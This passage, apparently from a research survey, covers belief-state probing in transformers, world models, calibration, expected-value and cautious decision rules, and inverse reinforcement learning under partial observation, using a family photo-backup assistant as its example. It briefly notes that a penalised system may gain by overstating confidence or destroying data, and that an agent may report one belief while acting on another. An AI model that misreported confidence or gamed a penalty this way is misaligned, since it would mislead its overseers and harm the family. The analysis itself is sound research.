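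Shai and colleagues used another process to test whether the network stored only its prediction of the next token. This process produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and then starts again. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the third depends on the first, so different first bits call for different beliefs. The researchers measured how far apart the network's activations placed each pair of beliefs. These distances matched the distances between the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. To find the full pattern, they had to combine the activations of all layers, because the last layer had lost some of the distinctions. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025),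 the same geometry appears in recurrent networks.

### Beliefs in ordinary language models

These networks had trained only on the process in question. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead tested six open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, on sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The researchers designed 30 of these processes for the study, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data. The prompt contained only the letters, so the model had to infer both how the process worked and its current state. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Probes on later positions reached a best R² of between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

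Part of that score comes from the last few letters rather than from a belief. They reveal a lot about the hidden state, and a probe with thousands of activations to draw on can exploit them. Balcells and colleagues checked this with sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before it, or on nothing at all. Probes still scored surprisingly high for three of the four families of processes, although the genuine sequences gave higher scores in most cases. The models' predictions were also less impressive than the probes' scores. Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model, typically predicted about as well as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters.

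The researchers then replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief, at the last ten positions, with the values for a different history. The model's output moved to what the new belief implied, and inserting a random belief did not have this effect. So the model uses at least part of what the probe finds. But the next-token prediction is itself a function of the belief, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

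Three-letter sequences are also very different from what a family's assistant reads. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a variable in ordinary-looking prose by pushing a language model's activations in one of eight directions while it wrote 400,000 short documents. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the current direction changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the documents alone. An observer who knew the whole process could identify the current direction 76% of the time, and random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A probe on the small transformer was right 58% of the time, with an R² of 0.49.

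However, a second transformer did nearly as well on the same documents, with 52% and an R² of 0.41. Its training documents had jumped between the eight directions at random, so it could learn to recognise each direction from the wording but not which one tends to follow which. Only about 0.08 of the first transformer's R² therefore comes from learning how the hidden state changes, and most of it comes from recognising the recent text.

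### Information that a network keeps but does not use

A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network's decisions depend on it. Post-training, in which developers train a network to act or answer as people want, can change one without changing the other. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. The networks first learned to predict sequences whose hidden state had two parts. Post-training then rewarded actions for matching one part, regardless of the other. To test whether the unrewarded part still influenced decisions, the researchers swapped histories that differed only in that part and recorded how much the network's choices changed.

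One form of post-training used a demonstrator whose choices did not depend on the ignored part. Afterwards, a probe could still read the portion relevant to the next token 98% as well as before, but the influence on choices fell to 15% of its original level. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for departing from the original network reached the same reward and kept the influence intact. Without the penalty, choices in the main experiments stopped depending on the ignored part, and Li and colleagues note that most current recipes omit the penalty. The information disappeared only in a stress test with ten times as much training and constant pressure to shrink the network's weights.

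Suppose post-training rewards the photo assistant only for a tidy disk. A probe of its activations might still detect that the backup copy is damaged, even though that information no longer affects whether the assistant deletes the originals. The percentages come from small networks, but the paper reports a similar separation in open language models.

### Good predictions from a bad map

Predicting the next step can require very little knowledge of the state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks tall, a program that picks columns at random, without information about the board, chooses a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

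The main test used taxi routes in Manhattan. Transformers learned to predict each turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, and a probe identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. The researchers then checked whether the models allowed the same continuations after different routes to the same intersection with the same destination, as they should. The true map would score 1 on this test. A model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the best model, trained on random walks, scored 0.50. A street map reconstructed from the best model's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The problem also showed up in use when the researchers forced a detour on 1% of turns, which reduced the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to about two-thirds.

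Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in large language models, using puzzles about seating three people. The state in these puzzles is the set of arrangements that the clues still allow, which is like a belief without probabilities. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had complete clues. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often accepted different further clues after each, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 on this test. The models studied date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

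In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute the conclusion about the taxi map. From the random-walk model's activations, they could decode 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also inserted the activations for one intersection and gave the model a turn. The intersection that became more active was the correct next one for 77% of the streets they tested.

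On this account, the model's world model of the streets is mostly right, but the filter that tracks the taxi's position sometimes fails. The activation patterns for more than 4,500 intersections overlap, and the signal for the taxi's position weakens late in a long ride when the destination is still far away. The pattern for a wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the model takes a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. Removing the noise from the position signal cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

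Both papers report that the model breaks down in unusual conditions, which would leave a passenger lost whatever the cause. But the cause matters for fixing the problem, since a better map would not help a system that loses its place. Beckmann and colleagues' detailed analysis covers the model that did best in the original tests, so it is weaker evidence about the models trained on shortest routes. The training objective can also matter. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The map reconstructed from this model was more coherent, although every model in the comparison scored 100% on predicting legal turns.

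The taxi model's activations also group intersections by which turns are legal there. This makes many errors harmless, because a turn that is legal at the mistaken intersection is often legal at the real one. Similarly, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found that when a network reconstructed an Othello board incorrectly from a list of moves, its version often still had the right set of legal next moves. Such grouping is more dangerous for a system that applies values to states. An intact backup copy and a damaged one allow exactly the same commands, but deleting the originals is worth +1 if the backup is intact and −100 if it is damaged.

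### Planets without gravity

The same 2025 paper trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and the model predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. The paper then trained the model further on a small sample of the gravitational forces acting on the planets, to test whether it would generalise as Newton's law does. The model predicted the forces poorly, and fitting formulas to its predictions on five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, none of them Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

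Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace this failure to the original network's design. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions are close together. They used continuous coordinates instead, added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up, and limited the network to the most recent positions. On simpler data, with one planet and a fixed sun, the network then developed representations of Newtonian forces. When given a longer history of positions, it instead fitted ellipses to the orbit, as Kepler had.

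The failure is therefore not inherent in transformers. But the short history works because two successive positions of a planet are enough to determine the next one. For the photo assistant, a short history would discard evidence, since a single red light means much less without the readings before it. The designer needs to know something about the hidden state before choosing how much history to allow.

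### Agents trained to describe their situation

A simulator contains the true state, so developers can use it to teach an agent to describe that state. *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) applies this method in a 9 × 9 grid of which the agent sees only a 5 × 5 window. The agent has to discover the goal and the rules, and gets a reward only at the end. At every step, it must also write a short text stating its position, its goal and subgoal, what it is carrying, and whether its last action brought it closer to success.

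The researchers compared these agents with otherwise identical ones on 60 tasks. Both kinds solved the easiest tasks. The extra training helped most on medium tasks, in which the agent had to create an object and then reach or hold it. It improved results on every one of these. It also gave considerably better results on almost half of the harder tasks, which involved placing one object beside another. Both kinds failed when an intermediate step required lining up two objects. On one medium task, text describing only goals and subgoals helped little, while text describing only position and progress worked well.

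Nasir and colleagues present the text as a readable account of what the agent believes, but the agent does not use the text to choose its actions. It computes both from the same activations, and Li and colleagues' results show that an agent can make decisions without using information in its activations. An agent might therefore correctly report what it is carrying and still act as if it were carrying nothing.

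Haile (2026), in *SkyNet*, tried a lighter form of supervision on MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that plans with a learned model of a game, using Skyjo, a card game in which many cards lie face down. Haile trained a version of MuZero to also predict the winner and the final ranking. This version did worse than standard MuZero early in training, but at its best it beat standard MuZero in 75.3% of 1,000 games. Haile calls it "belief-aware", but it never has to estimate a face-down card, so its better play is only indirect evidence that it has a belief about the hidden cards.

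### Calibration

A system's probabilities are calibrated if events to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 happen 90% of the time. An agent can win games without calibrated probabilities. Even a probe with a high R² may fail to distinguish a probability of 0.97 from one of 0.995, and the photo assistant's deletion threshold of 0.990 lies between them.

The pilot experiment in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* measured calibration in a very simple task. An agent receives noisy readings of a hidden label, either +1 or −1, and decides when to stop and guess. It gains 1 point for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and loses 0.05 each time it waits. The amount of noise is also hidden and varies between rounds. The experiment compared an ordinary recurrent memory with one that stores an estimate and its uncertainty.

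With noise levels like those in training, confidence and accuracy differed by about 0.025 on average for both kinds of memory. With noisier readings, the gap grew to 0.164 for the ordinary memory and 0.160 for the one that stores uncertainty. The two earned nearly the same rewards, and with only three training runs of each, the differences are too small to favour either. Training the memory that stores uncertainty on exact beliefs from the simulator made it perform slightly worse with the noisier readings. Its gap rose to 0.170 and its average reward fell from 0.650 to 0.634.

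Only the noise changed in this task, and the simulator held the right answer. Similarly, the researchers in the probing experiments chose the hidden variable and could calculate the correct belief. Nobody can do this for most of the facts a family's values depend on, such as whether a relative has another copy of an album. It is even harder to check what the mother believed when she deleted something. Getting a system to report what its activations contain is a separate problem.

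Checking calibration takes a lot of work, even for the backup drive. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.995 to each of 100 copies being intact, and someone opens them all and finds one damaged. That result roughly fits the assistant's estimate, but if 3% of such copies were damaged, there would still be a 19% chance of finding at most one in 100. At a 3% damage rate, each deletion loses the family about 2 points on average.

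## How are values applied when several states are plausible?

After one green light on the cheaper backup drive, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.923 to the copy being intact. Although that is by far the most likely state, the assistant should leave the originals alone. Deleting them gains 1 if the copy is intact and loses 100 if it is damaged, so the expected value of deleting is 0.923 × 1 − 0.077 × 100, or about −6.8, compared with 0 for leaving them alone.

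If b is the probability the assistant assigns to the copy being intact, the expected value of deleting the photos is b − 100 × (1 − b). This is positive only when b is above 100/101, or about 0.990. For a gain of g and a loss of L, the threshold is L / (L + g), which depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. If the family's loss were 10 instead of 100, the threshold would be about 0.909 and the assistant could delete the photos now.

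A learner that is also unsure what the family values has to average over reward functions as well as states. For an action a,

EV(a) = Σ_s Σ_R P(s, R) × R(s, a),

where P(s, R) is the joint probability that the world is in state s and that R is the right reward function. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) uses the same kind of average for decisions over many steps. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant work towards the same reward, but the assistant does not know the reward function. In the partially observable version, neither of them need see the whole state.

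### When facts and values are linked

Suppose the assistant now works for a new owner. It doesn't know whether her backup copy is damaged, or whether she treasures her photos or is indifferent to them. Deleting the originals gains 2 if the copy is intact. It loses 100 if the copy is damaged and she treasures the photos, and it is worth 0 if the copy is damaged and she is indifferent. From its experience with similar owners, the assistant has these probabilities:

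| | Treasures photos | Indifferent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy damaged | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Copy intact | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The expected value of deleting is 0.90 × 2 − 0.01 × 100 = +0.8. An assistant that kept only the totals and multiplied them would put the probability of a damaged copy of treasured photos at 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. It would then calculate 1.8 − 5 = −3.2 and decide against deleting. The totals leave out that people who treasure their photos look after their backups, so only 2% of their copies are damaged, compared with 18% for indifferent owners. The shortcut can also overestimate the value of deleting. If the two figures in the top row were swapped, with the totals unchanged, the true value would be −7.2 and the shortcut would still give −3.2.

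Models of assistance differ on whether they allow a link between the initial state and the person's values. *AssistanceZero* (2025) draws the initial state and the reward parameters from one joint distribution. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, do the same, and their robot starts with a probability for each goal given the state it sees. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, draw the user's intent and the initial state separately. Under that assumption, an assistant that found a carefully labelled photo archive would learn nothing from it about whether the owner cares about photos.

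Philosophers have discussed the same problem for a person who is unsure what is good. *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* (Podgorski 2020) gives an example in which an angel who knows what is good and never lies hands Heloise a box and tells her that opening it will be very good. The box holds one of two creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. On one theory of value, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2, and on a rival theory the numbers are reversed. Heloise gives each creature and each theory a probability of one half. If she treats the creature and the theory as independent, opening the box has an expected value of −0.5 on either theory, so she should leave it shut. But the angel's promise guarantees that the creature is the good one on whichever theory is true, so opening the box is worth +1. If an equally honest devil had promised something very bad,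 opening the box would be worth −2. The separate probabilities are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those must give the same answer in both.

Podgorski's remedy is to calculate the expected value under each theory using the probabilities of the facts given that theory, and then to average the results. For the new owner, deleting is worth 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 100 = −0.04 if she treasures the photos and 0.82 × 2 = 1.64 if she is indifferent. The average is 0.8, as before.

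In *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, Robinson replies that Heloise can ignore both the creatures and the theories, because she already knows what the angel promised and that it is honest. Robinson gives a parallel case in which nobody is unsure about values. A pie contains either stew (+1) or exploding ink (−2). Someone who knows only the pie's name should consider the two equally likely, so eating it has an expected value of −0.5. If a friend who is nice 90% of the time offers the pie, the expected value is +0.7, and if an enemy who is nice 10% of the time offers it, the expected value is −1.7. So leaving out relevant information can cause the same mistake even when all the uncertainty is about facts.

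Podgorski takes Heloise's case as evidence that uncertainty about what is truly good affects what a person ought to do. Robinson argues only that such cases don't establish this, and takes no side on the wider question. An assistant can act without settling that question, because whether an owner treasures her photos is a fact about her. It still has to account for the link between that fact and the condition of the drive.

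### When is it worth looking again or asking?

The assistant can also try to find out more before it acts. Let V(b) be the expected value of the best action under belief b. The value of information of a test or question is

VoI = Σ_y P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b),

where y runs over the possible results and b_y is the belief after result y. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, subtract the cost of asking and let the system ask the question with the highest remaining value. If no question has a positive value, the system acts.

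In the photo example at a belief of 0.923, the best action is to leave the originals alone, so V(b) is 0. A complete test of the copy would find it intact with probability 0.923, and the assistant could then delete the originals safely and gain 1. The test is worth doing if running it reduces the score by less than 0.923 points. Checking the light once more has no value, because the assistant would leave the originals alone whatever it showed. A green light would raise the belief only to 0.973, still below the 0.990 needed to delete, and a red light would lower it.

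Two more looks are together worth about 0.055 points, assuming that their errors are independent and the copy doesn't change in between. There is a 75% chance that both lights will be green, which would raise the belief to 0.991 and make deleting worthwhile. A system that calculates the value of only one look at a time would never take the first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limitation in their method, REVOIR, which also looks only one step ahead.

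The formula applies to questions about both facts and values, but the answers can differ greatly in worth. For the new owner, deleting straight away is worth 0.8. If the assistant first tests the copy, it can delete the originals when the copy is intact and leave them alone when it is damaged, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The test is therefore worth 1.0. Asking her whether she treasures the photos is worth only 0.02. If she says yes, the assistant avoids an action worth −0.04, and if she says no, it deletes as it would have without asking. An assistant that wrongly treated the two uncertainties as independent would value the same question at 0.9 and would interrupt her for very little benefit.

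Dong and colleagues tested their rule on hidden facts, such as which disease a patient has, and on hidden preferences, such as which flight a traveller would choose. A language model supplied the probabilities and predicted the answers to each question. In one test, a correct guess at an animal was worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10, with the same penalty for each question in both tasks. The system kept asking about diagnoses for several rounds after a comparison method with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. A fixed threshold works badly here because the right threshold depends on what is at stake.

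The rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, it scored 5.01 in one series of games, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20 points, it scored −0.96, worse than the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing. If the probabilities are accurate, the rule should not do worse on average than asking nothing, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The model's probabilities were also less well calibrated for diagnoses than for animals, although the diagnoses had higher stakes.

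REVOIR adds the possibility that the user will correct a mistake afterwards. It asks the user a question only if asking and then acting is worth more than acting now and perhaps being corrected. On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples from other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a question-answering test with a small model, allowing corrections led REVOIR to ask less and need fewer clarifications overall, whereas every other method needed more. Longer reasoning did not have this effect in ordinary reasoning models. It generally led them to ask fewer questions, whether or not asking would have helped.

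Language models played the users in these tests, and the assistant could see the state of the world, so only the user's intent was hidden. Corrections are less useful when a fact is hidden from both the user and the assistant. The mother can't object to a deletion if she doesn't know that the copy is damaged, and by the time she finds out, it is too late to correct the assistant.

Sometimes an agent will get the information without asking for it. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that sees the whole state but won't learn the true reward function until later. The best plan balances expected reward now against the ability to do well later under a range of possible reward functions. So an agent that maximises expected value will keep its options open if it expects to learn more.

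Learning about values can also involve dividing an option into finer ones, rather than only choosing between candidates already on a list (London and Mohseni, 2025, *Learning the Value of Value Learning*). For example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each expects to gain nothing from sharing it. They then realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can share it in a way that suits both.

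I. J. Good proved in 1967 that information about facts never lowers the expected value of a rational agent's decision if obtaining it uses no resources. The usual further condition is that the agent's actions do not change the probabilities of the states. London and Mohseni prove a similar result for dividing options into finer ones, where the expected gain is strictly positive. They assume that thinking uses no resources, that the agent is unsure how the finer options will compare, and that its present valuation equals the valuation it expects to reach after reflection. If each round of reflection uses the same amount of resources and adds less value than the one before, the agent should stop when the next round would add less value than the resources are worth.

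The gain comes from choosing the better of the finer options. An assistant that divides "clear the album" into "clear the duplicates" and "clear the originals" can choose to clear the duplicates, but it can only find out whether the copy is intact. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that asking the new owner about her values is always worth the interruption.

### One expected score or a spread of scores

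Hoang wants Charlie, the step that scores states, to output a spread of scores. An assistant that maximises expected value, has accurate probabilities and must choose now doesn't need that spread, because it can pick the best action by comparing the actions' expected values.

The spread does matter for deciding whether to investigate. Deleting the originals at a belief of 0.923 is worth −6.8 on average, which combines a likely gain of 1 with an unlikely loss of 100. An action certain to lose 6.8 has the same expected value, but no test could make it worthwhile. The spread doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from the drive or from the owner's values, and the assistant needs to know this to choose between running a test and asking a question. A table listing the score and joint probability for each pair of state and reward function would contain all of this, but it would be enormous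 for a realistic number of states.

Hoang suggests that Bob, who sets the rewards, might penalise reported uncertainty about the state, so that Alice, who acts, has a reason to improve the data and the calculations. Better data take resources that could have gone towards the scores themselves, and Hoang leaves open how to balance the two and how to judge how well each step is working. A large enough penalty would reward an assistant for erasing both the original photos and the copy, because it would then no longer be uncertain about their state. A system may also gain by reporting more confidence than it has.

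### Rules that guard against the worst states

Expected value can be a poor guide when the probabilities are wrong, and the example of 100 opened backups showed how hard such errors are to detect. Scale makes rare errors matter more. Hoang points out that an algorithm making billions of decisions a day will be wrong thousands of times a day even if it is right 99.9999% of the time. He also cites a result he proved with two colleagues, that if extreme errors in an imperfect measure of a goal are common enough, pushing the measure higher eventually makes it negatively correlated with the goal.

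Under maximin, a rule the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the assistant ignores probabilities and picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This protects the family even if the assistant's probabilities are badly wrong. But the worst outcome of deleting is −100 if damage is possible at all, so the assistant would refuse to delete even if the chance of damage were one in a million. Restoring ten pictures as a test would be pointless, since it couldn't rule out damage to the rest. Leaving the originals alone also carries a risk, because the laptop's disk could fail while the copy is damaged. Once the assistant counts that possibility, both actions have the same worst outcome, and it can't use maximin to decide between them.

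A designer can avoid this paralysis by having the assistant ignore states with a probability below, say, 1%. The assistant's choice then depends on how finely the designer divides the states. If the assistant distinguishes ten equally likely kinds of damage, a 7.7% chance of damage becomes ten chances of 0.77%. It then ignores all ten and deletes the photos, at an expected loss of 6.8.

A rule that averages over the worst 5% of outcomes, weighted by probability, doesn't have this flaw. At a belief of 0.995, that 5% consists of a 0.5% chance of losing 100 and a 4.5% chance of gaining 1, which averages −9.1, so the assistant leaves the originals alone. It would delete them only if its belief were above 0.9995. The designer can make the rule more or less cautious by changing the 5%, but under a more cautious rule the assistant also skips more deletions that would have helped the family.

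When the data support only a range of probabilities, as in the survey with missing answers, another rule is to find each action's lowest expected value over the range and choose the action for which that value is highest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a set of axioms for this rule in 1989. If the chance of damage is somewhere between 0.5% and 3%, deleting scores −2, so the assistant doesn't delete. The assistant can use this rule without claiming to know a precise probability, but its choice then depends heavily on the width of the range. If it can never bring the upper end below 1%, it will never delete anything, even if nearly all the copies are sound.

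Defenders of expected value can reply that the caution belongs in the reward function. If losing the photos is worse than −100, the designer should change the figure, and adding a cautious rule on top counts the same harm twice. There are also general arguments for maximising expected value, such as the result that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms chooses as if maximising it. London and Mohseni note that the most compelling of these arguments assume stable values, which an agent still working out its values may not have.

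London and Mohseni also describe an alternative from the philosopher Isaac Levi for agents who don't know how to weigh their values against each other. Under Levi's rule, the agent considers every possible weighting, rules out options that do badly under all of them, and uses secondary values to choose among the rest. Deleting the originals is better for disk space and leaving them alone is better for the photos, so neither option would be ruled out. A secondary preference for actions that can be undone would then favour leaving the originals alone.

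Maximising expected value can lead to paralysis too. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of one in a million to a reward function that assigns −1,000,000,000 to deleting any photo. That alone contributes −1,000 to the expected value of every deletion, so the assistant never deletes anything. Limiting the penalty that a candidate reward function can assign would prevent this, but the designer would have to choose the limit before knowing what the family values.

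A safer action sometimes makes the choice easier. Suppose the assistant can first copy the originals to a second drive, where copies are damaged 5% of the time, independently of the first drive. The chance that both copies are damaged is then about 0.4%, and deleting the originals is worth about +0.6, before subtracting for the resources the extra copy uses. An assistant that averages over the worst 5% of outcomes would delete the originals only after also copying them to a third drive of the same kind. Under maximin, the assistant would not delete them however many copies it made, because all the copies could be damaged.

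## How can preferences be inferred when the observer sees only part of what people did?

Suppose the family buys a household robot whose camera covers the kitchen and the front door but not the space between them. The mother can walk to the door through a narrow hall, past a vase that is easy to knock over, or take a longer way through the living room. She knows where the vase is and which way she went. The robot sees only when she leaves the kitchen and when she reaches the door. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) treats the problem of an observer who sees only part of what a person does separately from the problem of a person whose own observations are incomplete.

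### Adding up what might have happened

A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as a walk through the living room. The learner doesn't know which trajectory took place, so it adds up the probabilities of all the trajectories that fit what it saw. For observations o and a candidate reward function R,

P(o | R) = Σ_τ P(o | τ) × P(τ | R),

where τ runs over all possible trajectories. P(o | τ) comes from the observation model. P(τ | R) is the probability of the starting state, multiplied by the probability of each action under R (given by softmax choice, for example) and the probability of each state that follows.

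Suppose the mother takes the long way with probability 0.8 if she cares about the vase and 0.5 if she is indifferent. Her walk is slow, meaning it takes more than ten seconds, with probability 0.9 if she goes the long way and 0.3 if she goes through the hall. The probability of a slow walk is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 if she cares and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 if she is indifferent. So a slow walk is 1.3 times as likely if she cares. If the robot had seen her take the long way, the ratio would have been 1.6.

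Reconstructing her route first and inferring her values afterwards can mislead a learner, because the probability of each route depends on her values. After a slow walk, the probability that she took the long way is 0.72/0.78, or 0.92, if she cares, and 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, if she is indifferent. The long way is the best guess in both cases, so a learner that settles on it will treat each slow walk as if it had seen her take the long way. Starting from even odds, after ten slow walks it would put the odds that she cares at 110 to 1, when the evidence supports only 14 to 1.

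The number of possible trajectories grows quickly with their length. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 actions. The learner can avoid listing them all if each observation depends only on the state at that moment. It runs a filter for each candidate reward function, using that function to predict the person's next action. The product of the denominators from the filter's correction steps is P(o | R), the probability of the observations given that reward function. The observations therefore best support the reward function whose filter gave them the highest probability.

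### Leaving out the hidden steps

Ignoring hidden steps is the easiest approach, but it can badly mislead the learner. Suppose the camera covers the hall but not the living room, and the mother takes the long way through the living room on 70 of 100 walks to avoid the vase. If the learner discards those 70 walks and treats the other 30 as a complete record, it will conclude that she always passes the vase. The data are missing not at random, because avoiding the vase took her out of sight.

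Bogert and Doshi (2014), in *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions*, use a more careful version. Like most work in this area, it writes the reward as a weighted sum of features,

R(s, a) = Σ_k θ_k × φ_k(s, a),

where a feature φ_k might be 1 when the person passes the vase and 0 otherwise, and θ_k is its weight. Maximum entropy IRL looks for weights that make the expected count of each feature equal to its count in the observed behaviour, while committing to as little else as possible. Bogert and Doshi compare the two counts in visible states only. In the example, the model would have to predict 30 walks past the vase in 100, so the learner would not conclude that she always goes that way.

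A feature that occurs only in hidden states, such as stepping on the living-room rug, adds nothing to either count. Methods that adjust each weight according to the mismatch between its feature's two counts therefore have no information for setting that feature's weight. Bogert and Doshi used a slower search that doesn't need the mismatch, and they acknowledge that leaving states out makes the problem less constrained than the original.

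In a test of the method, two robots patrolled a building while a third watched from a doorway. The third robot inferred each patroller's reward function, predicted their movements and chose a moment to slip past. The method also modelled what happened when the patrollers met in a narrow corridor and one had to give way. In simulation, with 200 or 400 runs per data point, the third robot reached its goal unseen in at most 60% of runs. After watching for about 350 seconds, it did as well as a robot that already knew how the patrollers behaved. On physical robots, with about 10% of the patrol area in view, the success rate also rose to about 60% with longer watching.

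A version of the model that ignored the encounters became less accurate as more of the building became visible. With the whole building visible, it predicted the patrollers' actions no better than with 10% visible, because it could treat the encounters it now observed only as noise. Observing more of someone's behavior helps only if the model can account for the additional behavior.

### Filling in the hidden steps

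Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016) keep the hidden steps and estimate them by expectation–maximisation in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*. The expectation step uses the current weights to calculate the probability of each way of filling the gaps, then uses those probabilities to average the feature counts. The maximisation step finds new weights that match these averages. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that completing the data this way lets the learner use all states again, including those it can't see.

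Suppose the camera is back in its original position and 72 of the mother's 100 walks are slow. The learner starts by assuming that she takes the long way half the time. Then a slow walk has a 0.75 probability of being the long way and a fast walk has a 0.125 probability, so the expected number of long walks is 72 × 0.75 + 28 × 0.125 = 57.5. Repeating the calculation with 57.5% as the new assumption gives 62.3%, and further rounds converge to 70%. If she chooses by softmax with β = 1, the long way is worth about 0.85 points more to her than the hall, because log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

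This works only because the two routes usually take different amounts of time. If they took equally long, the timings would provide no evidence about her route, and the expected number of long walks would always match the starting assumption. A learner that began at 90% would still be at 90% after a thousand rounds. Its completed record would contain 90 invented long walks, and nothing in the record would show that they were invented.

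Bogert and colleagues replaced the optimisation problem with a simpler approximation. They proved that, under this approximation, the weights that make the incomplete data most likely also solve the maximum entropy problem with the gaps filled in. They ran the search from several random starting points and kept the result with the highest entropy, to avoid ending up with a poor solution.

One of their tests simulated a drone tracking a fugitive across a 3 × 4 grid, with forest hiding the fugitive's actions in some squares. In the other, people sorted 24 balls into two bins. Some of the balls were soft clay, representing ripe fruit, and had to keep their shape. Cameras and motion capture recorded the people's movements but not how hard they gripped. Because a gentle grip takes longer on average, the duration of each action gave evidence about the force, much like the timing of the mother's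 walks. Bogert and colleagues report that a robot arm learned from these recordings to sort the balls correctly and handle the soft ones gently.

The hidden part can also change from moment to moment. In *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion*, Bogert and Doshi give the example of two experts who work close together and block each other from the learner's view.

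### When the track is noisy

A camera that records every step can still record some of them incorrectly. Suppose the camera now covers both routes through frosted glass and reports the wrong one on 20% of walks. If the mother takes the long way 95% of the time, the camera will report it 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of the time. A learner that treats these reports as accurate will estimate her preference for the long way as log(0.77/0.23), or 1.2 points, when the correct figure is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. Her preference looks weaker because the sensor errors make her choices look more random than they are.

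In 2012, Kris Kitani and colleagues published a method for predicting where pedestrians in video would walk. It treats the reported track as noisy observations of hidden states. Arora and Doshi describe the underlying model as a hidden variable Markov decision process, which adds the probability of the learner's observation in each state to the usual components. The method adapts maximum entropy IRL to this model. Over a longer track, the learner can also use knowledge of how people move. For example, if the track shows someone passing through a wall and coming back within a second, the learner can attribute this to camera error.

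An observer's data often has both gaps and errors. In *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021), a robot learns to sort onions by watching a worker on a production line. Other workers sometimes block its view, and it can't always tell a blemished onion from a good one. The method searches for the most probable reward function after summing over the possible values of whatever is hidden. It learned more accurately and ran faster than the earlier expectation–maximisation method, but the robot had to know its own error rates in advance. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) also handles noisy observations, by extending the maximum entropy approach and solving it with expectation–maximisation.

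These experiments are small and several years old. They used short lists of hand-written features, and the learner usually knew how actions change the state. They are good evidence that the calculations work when the model is right, but only weak evidence of how well an assistant could infer preferences from a family's messages and files.

### Preferences from a single snapshot

In the most extreme case, the learner sees none of people's actions, only the result. In an example from an AIhub article, a visitor who sees a house of cards knows not to knock it down, because someone must have built it and nobody would have gone to that much trouble without caring about it.

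Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm. If s₀ is the state in which the learner starts work, then

P(s₀ | R) = Σ P(τ | R), summed over all trajectories τ that end in s₀.

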